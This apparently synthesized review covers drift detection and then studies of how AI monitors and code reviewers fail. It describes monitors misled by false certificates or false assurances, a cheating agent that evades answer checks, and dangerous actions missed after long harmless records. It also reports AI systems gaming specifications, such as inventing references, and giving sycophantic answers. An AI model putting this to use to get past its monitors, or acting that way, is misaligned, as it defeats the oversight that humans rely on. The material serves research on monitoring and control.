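Hong's world model was frozen and the baseline fixed, so neither adapted to the drift. Drift below the threshold went undetected because the extra error was too small to stand out within 700 steps, although Hong describes it as absorbed into normal variation. On HalfCheetah, a drift of 0.0002 per step, just below the lowest threshold for that robot, would total 0.2 after 1,000 steps. If detection depends mainly on total drift, the detector would have caught it in a longer run. Hong's runs all had the same maximum length, so their results don't separate the effect of drift speed from that of total drift.

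A monitor can also pick up slow drift without raising the alarm. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) gradually exaggerated the movements of a simulated moon lander. One detector scored a drifting step above the matching fault-free step 87% of the time, the highest rate of any detector, but took an average of 326 of the 334 available steps to raise the alarm. Its threshold was the highest score in a set of fault-free data, and drifting steps often scored below that until late in the run. A detector based on statistics of recent readings scored the drifting step higher 80% of the time, but raised the alarm after 81 steps.

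### Why a larger model made no difference

Hong repeated the test with world models of three sizes. On HalfCheetah, the largest had a normal prediction error of 0.145, compared with 0.254 for the smallest, but the threshold hardly moved. The reason, on Hong's account, is that the detector judges errors relative to their normal spread:

score = (current error − average normal error) / standard deviation of normal errors

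Suppose the standard deviation is 0.05 and a drift adds 0.15 to the error, which gives a score of 3. If a larger model halves both figures, the score is still 3. But if it halves only the standard deviation, the score rises to 6 and the drift becomes easier to detect. Hong's explanation therefore holds only if a better model also reduces the error caused by the drift.

The improvement may also have been too small to notice. If the added error grows with the square of the offset, the gain on HalfCheetah would lower the threshold by only about a quarter. A change that small could fall between the tested speeds, which were on average a factor of 1.8 apart, though Hong spaced them more closely near the expected thresholds.

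### The oscillating drift

Hong also tried an offset that rose and fell in a smooth wave every 100 steps. No detector caught it on any robot, even at the highest setting. Hong concludes that the positive and negative offsets cancel over each cycle and so don't show up in the prediction error, and warns that attackers could exploit this.

The wave was a much weaker disturbance than the steady drift. At a setting of 0.01, which Hong's detailed comparison on HalfCheetah uses, the steady drift reaches 7 by the end of a run, while the wave never exceeds 0.01. The steady drift multiplied the power of the error signal by about 200, and the wave left it roughly unchanged. But a wave of 0.01 is only a seventh of the total reached by the slowest steady drift in the experiment, so a disturbance that small would probably have gone unnoticed whatever its shape.

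At the highest setting, 0.5, the wave's size no longer explains the result. The wave stays more than 0.2 from zero for about 37 steps at a time, twice in every cycle, and changes by up to 0.03 per step. It is larger and changes faster than the steady drift that the most sensitive detectors caught on HalfCheetah, which totaled about 0.2 and changed by 0.0003 per step.

Cancellation doesn't obviously explain it either. Squaring removes the sign of an error, so offsets in either direction should tend to increase the squared error. The percentile detector also evaluates individual steps, so errors can't cancel over a full cycle. Perhaps the cancellation happens in the robot's movement, because a steady offset keeps pushing the robot off course while an alternating one lets it recover.

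On Walker2d, the detectors raise alarms in at least 12% of runs with almost no drift. They should do the same under a weak wave, but Hong reports detection rates near zero on every robot. Hong may have used different settings for the wave test or subtracted the false alarms. A fairer test would give the wave and the steady drift the same maximum size and report false alarms for both.

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that prediction error can miss patterns over time. Its experiments kept the amount of noise constant and changed only whether the noise at one step depended on earlier noise. On a simple test signal, a detector based on one-step prediction error did no better than chance. A detector that used statistics of the last ten readings ranked changed data above normal data 83% to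 89% of the time, so the readings did contain evidence of the change. The prediction-error detector did well, however, with one type of noise on a simulated robot arm.

### The robot that fell first

At a drift of 0.05 per step, well above Hopper's threshold, the robot fell after 25 steps on average and no detector raised an alarm. Hong estimates that the detectors need about 50 steps of drifting data, so a faster drift is not always easier to detect on this robot. The alarm came before the fall only at much higher speeds.

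Hopper was unstable even with almost no drift, falling in about half of those runs. A more sensitive detector would give earlier warnings, but on this robot it also raised more false alarms. Hong recommends that another system monitor such robots from outside.

### Baselines that follow the drift

A monitor whose baseline keeps updating can miss a drift however large it becomes. Many monitors update their baselines because normal conditions change. As an illustration, suppose a baseline moves 5% of the way to each new reading while the readings rise by 0.1 per step. The gap between them grows until 5% of it equals 0.1, and from then on the baseline rises as fast as the readings:

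gap = 0.1 / 0.05 = 2.0

The readings drift by 100 over 1,000 steps, but an alarm set at 3 never sounds because only a drift faster than 0.15 per step would trigger it. A world model that keeps training on incoming readings can fail in the same way, since it learns to predict the drift and no longer flags it as an anomaly. Hong's model was frozen, so it could not learn the drift.

Some designers try to keep bad data out of the baseline. *TrackShield* (2026), a defense for software that tracks moving objects, uses the same kind of moving average but leaves out frames with high anomaly scores. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) proposes excluding flagged events from a user's baseline until someone resolves them. These rules guard against sudden attacks, but in the illustration the monitor never flags anything, so every drifting reading enters the baseline.

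### Fixed references and cumulative sums

One remedy is to compare each new batch of data with a fixed set collected before any drift, as *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) does with data from online shops. The gap between the two then keeps growing for as long as the drift continues.

Another remedy is to add up small deviations. The statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, in 1954. It keeps a running total:

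new total = max(0, old total + deviation − allowance)

The deviation is how far a reading lies above the reference, in standard deviations. The allowance, usually half the shift the designer wants to catch, stops ordinary noise from building up in the running total. The alarm sounds when this total passes a limit. A second total covers downward shifts.

The next table extends the illustration, with an allowance of 0.5, a limit of 5 and no noise.

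| Reference | Alarm rule | Drift of 0.1 per step | Drift it never catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Gap above 3 | Alarm at step 31 | None |
| Fixed | CUSUM | Alarm at step 15 | None |
| Moving by 5% | Gap above 3 | No alarm | Up to 0.15 per step |
| Moving by 5% | CUSUM | Alarm at step 18 | Up to 0.025 per step |

Noise also causes false alarms at these settings, on average one every 465 readings according to JMP, a maker of statistics software. A lasting shift of one standard deviation triggers the alarm after about 10 readings, compared with 44 for a standard chart that judges each reading separately. For a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, the figures are 139 and 281.

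Hong tried CUSUM and got false alarms in more than 95% of cases without drift. Hong concludes that the method doesn't suit prediction errors, because they vary over a run even when nothing is wrong. But a rate of one false alarm per 465 readings would cause a false alarm in about 78% of 700-step runs, even if the errors met all the method's assumptions. The alarm limit has to suit the length of the run. Nasvytis and colleagues applied CUSUM to separate fault-free runs, recorded the highest total in each and set the limit so that only 1% of those totals exceeded it.

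A higher limit delays the alarm. When Mittag and colleagues compared fifteen detectors, each with a false alarm rate of about 5% per step, CUSUM took an average of 182 steps to detect a fault, while the fastest detector took 11. Most of the faults in that comparison were sudden, though, and CUSUM has less of an advantage on sudden faults.

### When the world has really changed

Suppose a robot starts carrying a heavier load, and its readings shift permanently by one standard deviation. With a fixed reference, a CUSUM detector that restarts after each alarm will raise a new one about every 10 readings until someone updates the reference. A fixed reference can also be wrong from the start, as the Hitomi satellite's frozen bias estimate was.

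A moving baseline adapts to the heavier load without help, but it also adapts to faults. Suppose the readings suddenly jump by 10 and the baseline moves 5% of the way toward each new reading. An alarm that sounds when a reading is more than 3 away from the baseline will sound for 24 readings and then stop, whatever caused the jump. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) describes a more selective method, which updates its model of normal behavior when similar anomalies recur. But a lasting fault can also cause similar anomalies to recur, so the method could still learn to treat the fault as normal.

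A monitor needs evidence beyond the reading that changed to tell a real change from a fault. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses outcomes as that evidence. For example, suppose a hospital system predicts patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. If the patients become somewhat younger but the risk at each age stays the same, the monitor adjusts without raising an alarm. It raises an alarm if a new microbe makes children sicker than the system predicts.

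For Hong's robots, the joint angles could provide that evidence, because the drift affected only the velocity readings. If a joint's velocity reading is higher than the rate at which its angle is changing, the velocity sensor is probably wrong. A heavier load would change how the joint moves, but the two readings would still agree.

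## AI monitors that are told the answer is correct

A language model that checks another model's work can treat a claim in its instructions as true, such as the claim that a certain final answer is correct. Researchers often supply the correct answer when they test monitors that read a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. The prompts in *FAPO* (2025) give a model the true answer and instruct it to find the first error in a mathematical solution, as does a monitor prompt in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026). A monitor that has the answer can catch many bad solutions by checking only the last line.

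In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a monitor's apparent skill comes from that comparison. They also changed the supplied answer while leaving the solution untouched, to isolate that answer's effect on the monitor.

### The solutions and the monitors

The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions for testing AI models. Yeadon and colleagues kept 79 physics questions that had a single exact answer and needed several steps of reasoning. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered all 79 in numbered steps, which gave 237 solutions with no planted errors.

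Each solution has two labels, one for whether the final answer is right and one for the first step, if any, that states something false. The labels show 130 clean solutions, 83 with an error and a wrong answer, and 24 with an error but the right answer. Yeadon and colleagues call these 24 the critical group, because a monitor that checks only the answer will pass all of them. One of these solutions addressed whether a violin's resonance frequency rises or falls when a mute is on the bridge. It argued that an amplitude falls, and answered "down". That answer is right because the mute adds mass, which lowers the frequency, but the argument was about the wrong quantity.

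Eight language models served as monitors. Each had to decide whether a solution contained an error and name the first false step, under four main conditions:

- **Blind:** the monitor sees only the question and the solution.
- **Hint:** it also sees the correct answer, but the prompt calls this answer unverified.
- **Certified:** the prompt says the answer is known to be correct, and warns that a solution can reach a correct answer and still contain a false step.
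- **Revise:** the monitor sees its own blind verdict, then the certified answer, and may change its mind.

The main score is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of flawed solutions the monitor flags and the share of clean solutions it passes. Guessing scores 0.5. DeepSeek V4 Flash shows why both shares matter. When blind, it flagged 97.2% of flawed solutions, more than any other monitor, but passed only 7.8% of clean ones, so its balanced accuracy was (0.972 + 0.078) / 2 = 0.525.

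### What the certified answer improved

Average balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 for blind monitors to 0.712 for monitors given the hint and 0.796 for monitors given the certified answer. With the certified answer, the miss rate fell from 38% to 16% and the false alarm rate from 35% to 24%, so the monitors were not simply flagging more.

A program that only compared final answers would have beaten them. It would flag the 83 wrong answers, or 77.6% of the 107 flawed solutions, and pass every clean solution, for a balanced accuracy of 0.888. But it would miss the entire critical group and could not identify a false step.

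The monitors' gains also came from wrong-answer solutions, where recall, the share of flawed solutions a monitor flags, rose by 0.299. In the critical group, recall fell from about 0.52 to 0.44, a change of −0.083 (95% confidence interval −0.196 to +0.030). Certification may have lowered recall there or had no effect, but the interval rules out a gain near 0.299. All eight monitors gained more on wrong answers than in the critical group.

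Giving monitors the certified answer also hid large differences in their ability. Qwen3-32B barely beat chance when blind, at 0.528, but with the certified answer it flagged 96.2% of wrong-answer solutions, compared with 98.8% for Fable 5, the best blind monitor. Among the 154 solutions with right answers, average balanced accuracy rose only from 0.586 to 0.597. The monitors passed more of both the clean and the flawed ones, so they had mostly become more lenient.

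The answer helped the monitors find errors, though less than it helped them raise alarms. They named the exact first false step in 37.9% of flawed solutions, up from 26.1%. More of their flags also came after the true first error, which would happen if they were working backward from the conclusion.

Writers on AI judges call this weakness "fallacy oversight", which *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes as ignoring errors in the reasoning and looking only at the final result. Psychologists have long known of a similar weakness in people, belief bias, which is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found belief bias in most of the language models it tested.

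The critical group is the weakest part of the evidence because it has only 24 solutions, and all but two of them, the violin one being an exception, gave a valid argument for their answer. In those 22, eight of the errors were in abandoned lines of thought or were repaired later, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips that could not change the answer. A monitor that passes an error the solver later fixed has broken the study's rules, but it has hardly missed a warning sign.

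The labels are uncertain too. Physicists labeled 174 of the 237 solutions, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 labeled all 237 through a debate. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label, and set 16 of the 24 labels in the critical group. The physicists and the AI debate agreed 95.6% of the time on whether the final answer was right, but only 79.3% of the time on whether there was an error. When both named a false step, they chose the same one about half the time.

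### Changing only the certificate

Wrong-answer solutions and critical ones may differ in other ways, such as how obvious their errors are. Yeadon and colleagues controlled for this by keeping each solution fixed and changing only what the monitor was told about the answer.

Psychologists have used this method on forensic examiners. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes an early study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Some of those changes could have been ordinary inconsistency. Yeadon and colleagues reduced that problem by running seven of the monitors at their least random setting, and left out the eighth, Kimi K3, because it did not allow this.

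In the first test, they certified the wrong answers in 82 solutions as correct. Flagging fell by 0.659 compared with the true certificate (95% interval 0.602 to 0.711). It was also 0.389 below the blind level, meaning the monitors caught fewer errors than when they had no answer.

In 177 cases, a monitor working blind had correctly identified the false step. The monitors passed only 2 of those cases when given the true certificate, but 98 (55%) when given the false one.

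The second test used 50 clean solutions, with a certificate containing a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. Flagging rose by 0.580 (0.451 to 0.699). Of the 199 new flags, 165 (82.9%) were for a step inside the solution rather than its conclusion. The labels show no errors in those steps, so an engineer who trusted the monitor's report would look for a mistake in correct working.

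If the certificate had been true, the solution would have had to contain an error, so it made sense for the monitors to raise an alarm, but not to name a particular sound step as the error. The response form may have contributed, since it asked for a step number whenever there was an error. Like Cruise's collision software, the monitors had no category for "can't tell", which here would mean that the answer doesn't match but they can't find the error.

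### Stronger monitors were not safer

The table lists the seven monitors from weakest to strongest. The last three columns give changes in the share of solutions flagged.

| Monitor | Blind balanced accuracy | Wrong answer certified, compared with true certificate | Wrong answer certified, compared with blind | Sound work contradicted, compared with true certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.525 | −0.195 | −0.183 | +0.208 |
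| Qwen3-32B | 0.528 | −0.561 | −0.232 | +0.458 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.540 | −0.744 | −0.244 | +0.720 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.595 | −0.815 | −0.585 | +0.660 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.632 | −0.793 | −0.268 | +0.720 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.795 | −0.720 | −0.573 | +0.633 |
| Fable 5 | 0.844 | −0.787 | −0.641 | +0.658 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash changed least because it flags nearly everything whatever the prompt says. When told the answer was correct, Fable 5 went from flagging 83% of the wrong-answer solutions to 19%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 84% to 27%. Both then caught fewer errors than any other monitor in the table had caught blind. They fell so far partly because they started higher, but their skill clearly didn't protect them. Expertise only partly protects people. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment in which very experienced radiologists' accuracy in rating mammograms fell from 82% to 46% when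 a supposed AI system gave a wrong suggestion, while inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

Models do not always defer to a supplied answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told thirteen AI judges to grade answers against a reference, then swapped the reference for a false one. Many judges relied on their own knowledge instead and marked answers wrong even when they matched the false reference. With randomly chosen false references, GPT-4o's grading accuracy on science questions dropped from 98.5% to 49.8%, though GPT-5's dropped only about two points. Judges followed the reference more readily on fast-changing facts, where their own knowledge was presumably weaker. The two results are consistent if models defer to a supplied answer mainly when they have no firm answer of their own, which must often be the case on Humanity's Last Exam.

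Letting the monitor check the facts itself doesn't seem to help much either. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave AI judges tools to run code and query databases, and added one false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In 67% and 75% of the two Claude judges' reversals, the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion, and then overrode it to agree with the expert. This is close to noticing a warning sign and excusing it. The physics monitors gave only a one-sentence reason for each verdict, so Yeadon and colleagues can't say whether the monitors noticed the false step and excused it or stopped seeing it as false.

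Warnings in the prompt do not reliably stop monitors from deferring to a claim that the answer is correct. The certified prompt already contained such a warning. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, telling the judge not to defer to earlier reviews cut harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also cut helpful ones, where the note had corrected a wrong verdict, from 30% to 12%. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested one model on one task and found that neither a warning nor written reasoning reduced the influence of earlier scores.

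### One step at a time

A monitor that has to stop an AI agent before it acts can't wait to see the agent's conclusion. Yeadon and colleagues simulated this by showing monitors a solution one step at a time, with later steps hidden and no reference answer. They counted a solution as flagged if the monitor objected to any step. Average balanced accuracy was 0.614, slightly below the 0.637 in the blind condition. The monitors identified the faulty step in 19.6% of flawed solutions, compared with 26.1% in the blind condition.

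False alarms add up in this setup. If a monitor wrongly objects to 3% of sound steps, independently, it will flag 31% of clean twelve-step solutions. Fable 5 still passed 96.7% of clean solutions, but DeepSeek V4 Flash passed only 17.8%. The condition also hides later context that might explain an odd step, so the drop in accuracy can't be attributed to the missing conclusion alone.

### When deferring is rational

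The prompt told the monitors that the answer was correct, and a monitor that treats this as true should change its verdict. Of the 237 solutions, 107 (45%) contain an error. Among the 154 whose answers match a true certificate, only 24 (16%) do. A solution whose answer doesn't match must contain an error.

How much weight a monitor's objection deserves once the answer is known to be right depends on how accurate the monitor is. When not told that the answer was right, the average monitor flagged about 52% of the critical group and 35% of clean solutions. Among the 154 right-answer solutions, that is about 12 correct flags and 45 false alarms, so only about 22% of its flags are correct. Dropping most of them after learning that the answer is right would improve accuracy. Fable 5 flagged only 4% of clean solutions, or about 5. If it caught even a third of the critical group, about 60% of its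 flags on right-answer solutions would be correct, and it should usually keep them.

If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, as in the odd-command example, a monitor should still raise an alarm when the chance of error is 16%. Flagging all 154 solutions would catch 24 errors and produce 130 false alarms, or about 5.4 false alarms per catch, which is within the limit of nine. A matching certificate would therefore not justify a pass by itself.

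All of this assumes that the certificate is true. Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, judged 16 of the official answers wrong or unphysical, and used corrected answers in their experiment. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam and accepted only 668 of its 2,500 items unchanged, although many of the others had a faulty question rather than a wrong answer. If a model has memorized a wrong official answer, its solution will match the certificate for a reason unrelated to physics.

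Rational deference is hardest to defend when the monitor is looking for misconduct, for which the physics errors are only a stand-in. An ordinary mistake usually spoils the answer, so only 22% of flawed solutions matched the true certificate, while all of the clean ones did. A match is therefore evidence of sound work. But an agent that cheats and takes care to deliver the right output would match every time, just as an honest one would. The likelihood ratio would be 1, so a match shouldn't make the monitor less suspicious. Nor should a label declaring a piece of code safe, if an attacker can write the label. None of the physics errors was an attempt to fool anyone, so the study doesn't measure how often these monitors would miss deliberate sabotage.

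### Reading before being told the answer

Forensic laboratories have a procedure called linear sequential unmasking for handling information that is useful but biasing. An examiner studies the crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's. *Biased and Biasing* links the FBI laboratory's greater emphasis on this order to its false identification of a man named Mayfield, an error that investigators blamed partly on circular reasoning. The procedure also limits how examiners may revise their analysis after they see the suspect's print, and *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* adds that they should document any changes.

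In the revise condition, AI monitors follow the same order, judging each solution before they see the answer, but there is no limit on changes. This condition gave the best results for finding errors, with monitors naming the exact false step in 41.8% of flawed solutions. Its balanced accuracy was 0.783, just below the 0.796 for certification from the start. After seeing the answer, monitors flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer solutions they had passed, but only 18.0% of the critical ones.

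The monitors also withdrew flags after seeing the certified answer. Compared with a control in which they reconsidered their verdicts without seeing any answer, the certified answer raised the withdrawal rate by 41 percentage points on clean solutions and by 19 points in the critical group. On average, then, the monitors did distinguish between mistaken and correct objections, but they also retracted correct ones. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B withdrew flags at about the same rate whether or not the solution contained an error.

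Committing first can go wrong if the monitor can then no longer see the evidence. *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (2026) had a judge take notes on two answers and then choose between them from the notes alone, which made the judge's evaluations worse. In the revise condition, the monitor could still see the full solution.

Keeping the blind verdict on file also lets a person review every flag that the monitor later withdraws. At the average rates, a typical monitor shown the certificate would drop about 19 false alarms and 2 correct flags from the 57 or so flags on solutions with right answers. A reviewer would read roughly eight sound solutions for each real error recovered.

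## AI code reviewers and agent monitors: what they miss and what they excuse

Few monitors in actual use receive a certified answer, but most receive some kind of reassurance. An AI model that reviews code for security flaws may also see who wrote the code and what an automated scanner concluded. A monitor that reads an AI agent's record often sees the agent's own account of its work. When such a monitor misses a problem, it may have noticed the problem but accepted an innocent explanation, or it may never have noticed it. The two failures look the same from outside because neither raises an alarm.

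### The same code with a different note

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, showed eight language models the same code with different notes attached. For C and C++, they used 435 functions with a known security flaw and their repaired versions, which let them measure false alarms as well as detection. They also used 2,212 flawed functions in Java and Python, without repaired versions.

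The notes came in opposing pairs. In one pair, an automated scanner had marked the code safe or vulnerable. In another, the code had passed or failed the security checks a company runs before accepting a change. Other pairs varied the author's reputation or the wording of the task. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each model flagged the C and C++ code when the scanner note was alarming rather than reassuring.

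| Model | Flawed code, "safe" to "vulnerable" | Repaired code, "safe" to "vulnerable" | Flawed code, passed to failed | Repaired code, passed to failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | +41 | +45 | +20 | +19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +28 | +32 | +10 | +13 |
| Qwen3 Coder | +28 | +24 | +10 | +9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +25 | +20 | +17 | +22 |
| LLaMA 4 | +9 | +9 | +10 | +9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4 | +5 | +8 | +16 |
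| GPT 5.2 | −9 | −11 | 0 | −1 |
| Mistral Small 3 | −9 | −14 | +22 | +22 |

Flag rates for flawed and repaired code rose and fell together. Across all the notes, each extra point of detection came with 0.994 extra points of false alarms. Between 49% and 55% of flags were correct, and random flagging would score 50% on a set that is half flawed. Shahriar and colleagues argue that a note changes how readily a model flags code, but not how well it can tell flawed code from repaired code. GPT 5.2 and Mistral sometimes flagged less code when the note called it vulnerable.

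Only part of each gap comes from excused flaws, because the alarming notes also made the models flag more code. Compared with a prompt with no note, the "safe" verdict lowered the share of flawed functions caught by 18 percentage points for Qwen3 Coder and 12 for Claude. A note that the code had passed its checks lowered it by only 5 and 2 points. The wording of the task could have a larger effect than either note. A sentence about how recognizing safe code prevents delays lowered detection by 25 points on average, while a warning about the damage from a breach barely changed it.

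### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's ability to tell good from bad from its willingness to flag. Suppose the reviewer assigns every function a suspicion score. Scores for sound code follow a bell curve centered on 0, and scores for flawed code follow a bell curve centered on a higher number, both with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two centers, the separation, measures ability. The reviewer flags every function that scores above a threshold, so the threshold measures willingness:

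hit rate = Φ(separation − threshold)

false alarm rate = Φ(−threshold)

The hit rate is the share of flawed functions that are flagged, and Φ(z) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of z. The last column of the table assumes that half the functions are flawed.

| Separation | Threshold | Hits | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 77% | 23% | 77% |
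| 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% | 7% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 54% | 50% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 26% | 23% | 53% |

With a separation of 1.5, raising the threshold from 0.75 to 1.5 cuts the hit rate from 77% to 50% and the false alarm rate from 23% to 7%. The reviewer misses more than twice as many flaws, although it can tell flawed code from sound code as well as before.

The bottom two rows look more like the experiment. Hits and false alarms fall by almost the same amount, and the share of correct flags stays just above half. This happens when the separation is close to zero, so the models could barely tell a flawed function from its repaired version. The test is hard, since the two versions may differ by a single check. But because these models had very little ability to begin with, their results also weaken the finding that notes leave ability intact.

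*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) used the same collection of C and C++ functions, and its results show how misleading a hit rate can be. Without any notes, a model called deepseek-chat flagged 45% of flawed functions and about 27% of repaired ones. Another, deepseek-flash, flagged 78% of flawed functions but also 64% of repaired ones. By the formulas above, their separations are about 0.5 and 0.4, so deepseek-flash was slightly worse at telling flawed functions from repaired ones despite its much higher hit rate.

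### When a note should change the verdict

Raising the threshold is right when the note is usually correct. With a separation of 1.5, a score of 0.75 is equally likely to come from flawed or sound code, while a score of 1.5 is about three times as likely to come from flawed code. Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 1.5 is therefore correct if the note cuts the odds of a flaw to about a third. A reviewer with a separation near zero can barely tell flawed code from sound code, so even a slightly informative note should often decide its verdict.

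Strict thresholds also make sense when flaws are rare. If one function in a hundred is flawed, the lower threshold catches about 27 more flaws in every 10,000 functions but raises about 1,580 more false alarms. That is about 58 false alarms for each extra flaw caught, compared with a limit of nine in the odd-command example.

Shahriar and colleagues accept that some notes carry real information, but still call the effect bias. They argue that a reviewer that responded to an alarming note by looking more closely would not flag more sound code. But a reviewer that lowered its threshold for a good reason would also flag more sound code, so the argument isn't decisive. The sentence about delays is also a poor test of bias, because it tells the reviewer that false alarms have a downside. A reviewer that then flags less is arguably following the prompt.

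The models' stated reasons are better evidence. GPT 5.2 flagged nine flawed functions only when the prompt attributed them to a distinguished security engineer. It named the real flaw in two of them, was partly right about two more and was wrong about the other five. In one, it missed an input that could crash the program and reported a memory problem that did not exist. Similarly, a false certificate led the physics monitors to blame correct steps.

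Facts with little bearing on security also influenced the models. Across the five open models, a note about the author's record of making code run faster changed detection by an average of 24 points, compared with 18 for a note about security experience.

Across all eight models, notes about the author had about twice as much effect on flaws that require following a program's state as on flaws with a recognizable pattern. The theory predicts this if the subtler flaws score closer to the threshold.

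### Claims that a reviewer can check

If notes only moved a threshold, a reviewer would follow false assurances and false alarms equally. Liu and Gao tested this with notes about specific lines of code. They wrote a program that lists a function's risky operations, the checks that protect each one and any missing checks. Then they falsified some of its notes. For a false assurance, they might write that line 12 checks an index when it only returns an error code. For a false alarm, they wrote that a repaired function lacked a check it had. They compared each false note with true notes about the same operations, in 16,572 reviews across 11 model configurations.

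False assurances often led models to miss more flaws. With true notes, deepseek-chat caught 75% of flawed functions, but with false assurances it caught 64%. The rates for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 each fell by 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any configuration, and sometimes raised it. The share of repaired functions that deepseek-chat correctly cleared rose from 67% with true notes to 79% with false alarms, because the alarms directed it to the right line, where it found the check.

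Liu and Gao then fixed their hypothesis and analysis before testing seven new models. On average, false assurances moved verdicts 11 points toward what the note claimed, and false alarms moved them 6 points away from it. A change in the models' willingness to flag can't produce that difference.

In its written answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check the claims one by one, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, and wrongly rejected only 2% of the true assurances. This suggests that the model could usually tell that a check was missing when asked, but often didn't look if a note said the check existed.

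In 57 pairs of functions, the notes on the repaired function included false alarms and those on the flawed one included false assurances. Deepseek-chat refuted every false alarm in 48 of the repaired functions, but every false assurance in only 36 of the flawed ones. Difficulty may explain some of this gap, since it takes more work to show that a check is absent than to find one that is present.

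Checking the claims in a separate step helped. A first call compared each claim with the code, and the reviewer then saw which claims the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 54% to 66% when the assurances were false, and did not lower it when the notes were true. The gain for qwen-plus was 6 points, which could be chance. Instructing the reviewer to treat assurances as unverified initially raised detection by 18 points, but on new functions the gain shrank to 8 points and was no longer significant.

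Misses of this kind are hard to classify. The reviewer never noticed that a check was missing, so its answer doesn't excuse the omission. But it didn't look because it had already accepted an innocent explanation.

### AutoMonitor-Bench

Security flaws are only one thing a monitor might look for. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, collected 3,010 cases of AI systems answering questions, writing code and solving problems. Half contain misconduct, and each of these has a harmless counterpart. The misconduct falls into three groups:

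- **Safety and permission violations**, such as code with a security hole or help with a harmful request.
- **Sycophancy and bias**, where a hint in the prompt leads the AI to a wrong answer it would not otherwise have given.
- **Specification gaming**, where the AI appears to succeed without doing the task, for instance by inventing academic references after learning that nobody will check them.

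Yang, Hu and colleagues tested 22 language models as monitors. Miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%, and models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). The correlation would have been much stronger if the models had differed only in their thresholds for raising an alarm, so they also differed in ability. GLM-4.7 and Grok 4 Fast balanced the two rates comparatively well, while many others did worse on both than at least one other model.

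Safety violations were the easiest to catch. When the prompt required monitors to quote evidence for any misconduct they reported, they missed fewer of these violations but raised many more false alarms. Yang, Hu and colleagues suggest that having to quote evidence led monitors to read too much into harmless passages.

Sycophancy showed the opposite pattern, with many misses and few false alarms, and asking for evidence barely helped. Yang, Hu and colleagues think the signs may be spread too thinly across a response for a monitor to quote one passage. If so, the monitors missed the sycophancy because they didn't notice it. But monitors also excuse sycophancy. In an example from Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, a model stated that it had relied on an answer planted in the question's metadata, and the monitor classed this as a reasonable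 use of the information.

That paper also found that the monitor was often oversensitive. For one model, Qwen3-14B, it estimates that in 54.7% of cases the monitor raised an alarm even though the model had kept its original answer. The estimate is the overall flagging rate multiplied by the overall rate of keeping the answer, which is accurate only if the two were unrelated. A monitor that worked at all would flag changed answers more often than unchanged ones, so the true figure would be lower.

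### What training changed

Yang, Hu and colleagues also built a training set of 153,581 examples and used all or part of it to train a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, as a monitor. Training on safety violations in code cut the share of those violations it missed from 59% to zero, with a false alarm rate of only 3%. No change of threshold could have produced this result, so the monitor had become better at detecting them. But the same monitor then missed 86% of specification gaming in code.

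A monitor trained on sycophancy in question answering had low miss rates for almost every type of misconduct, but its false alarm rates ran from 64% to 93%, so it had mostly learned to flag nearly everything.

With the full training set, the monitor raised fewer false alarms overall and caught more safety violations. But it missed 70% of specification gaming, which it had not trained on, compared with 49% before any training. It may have learned too narrow a definition of misconduct and classified anything unlike its training examples as harmless. A stricter threshold for flagging misconduct could also explain part of the change, since false alarms fell. Either way, a company that tested this monitor only on the kinds of misconduct in its training data would conclude that it had improved.

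### Long records

The record of an AI agent's work on a coding project can exceed 500,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read. Length alone makes monitors worse at catching dangerous actions. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed such actions 2 to 30 times more often when the actions came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity.

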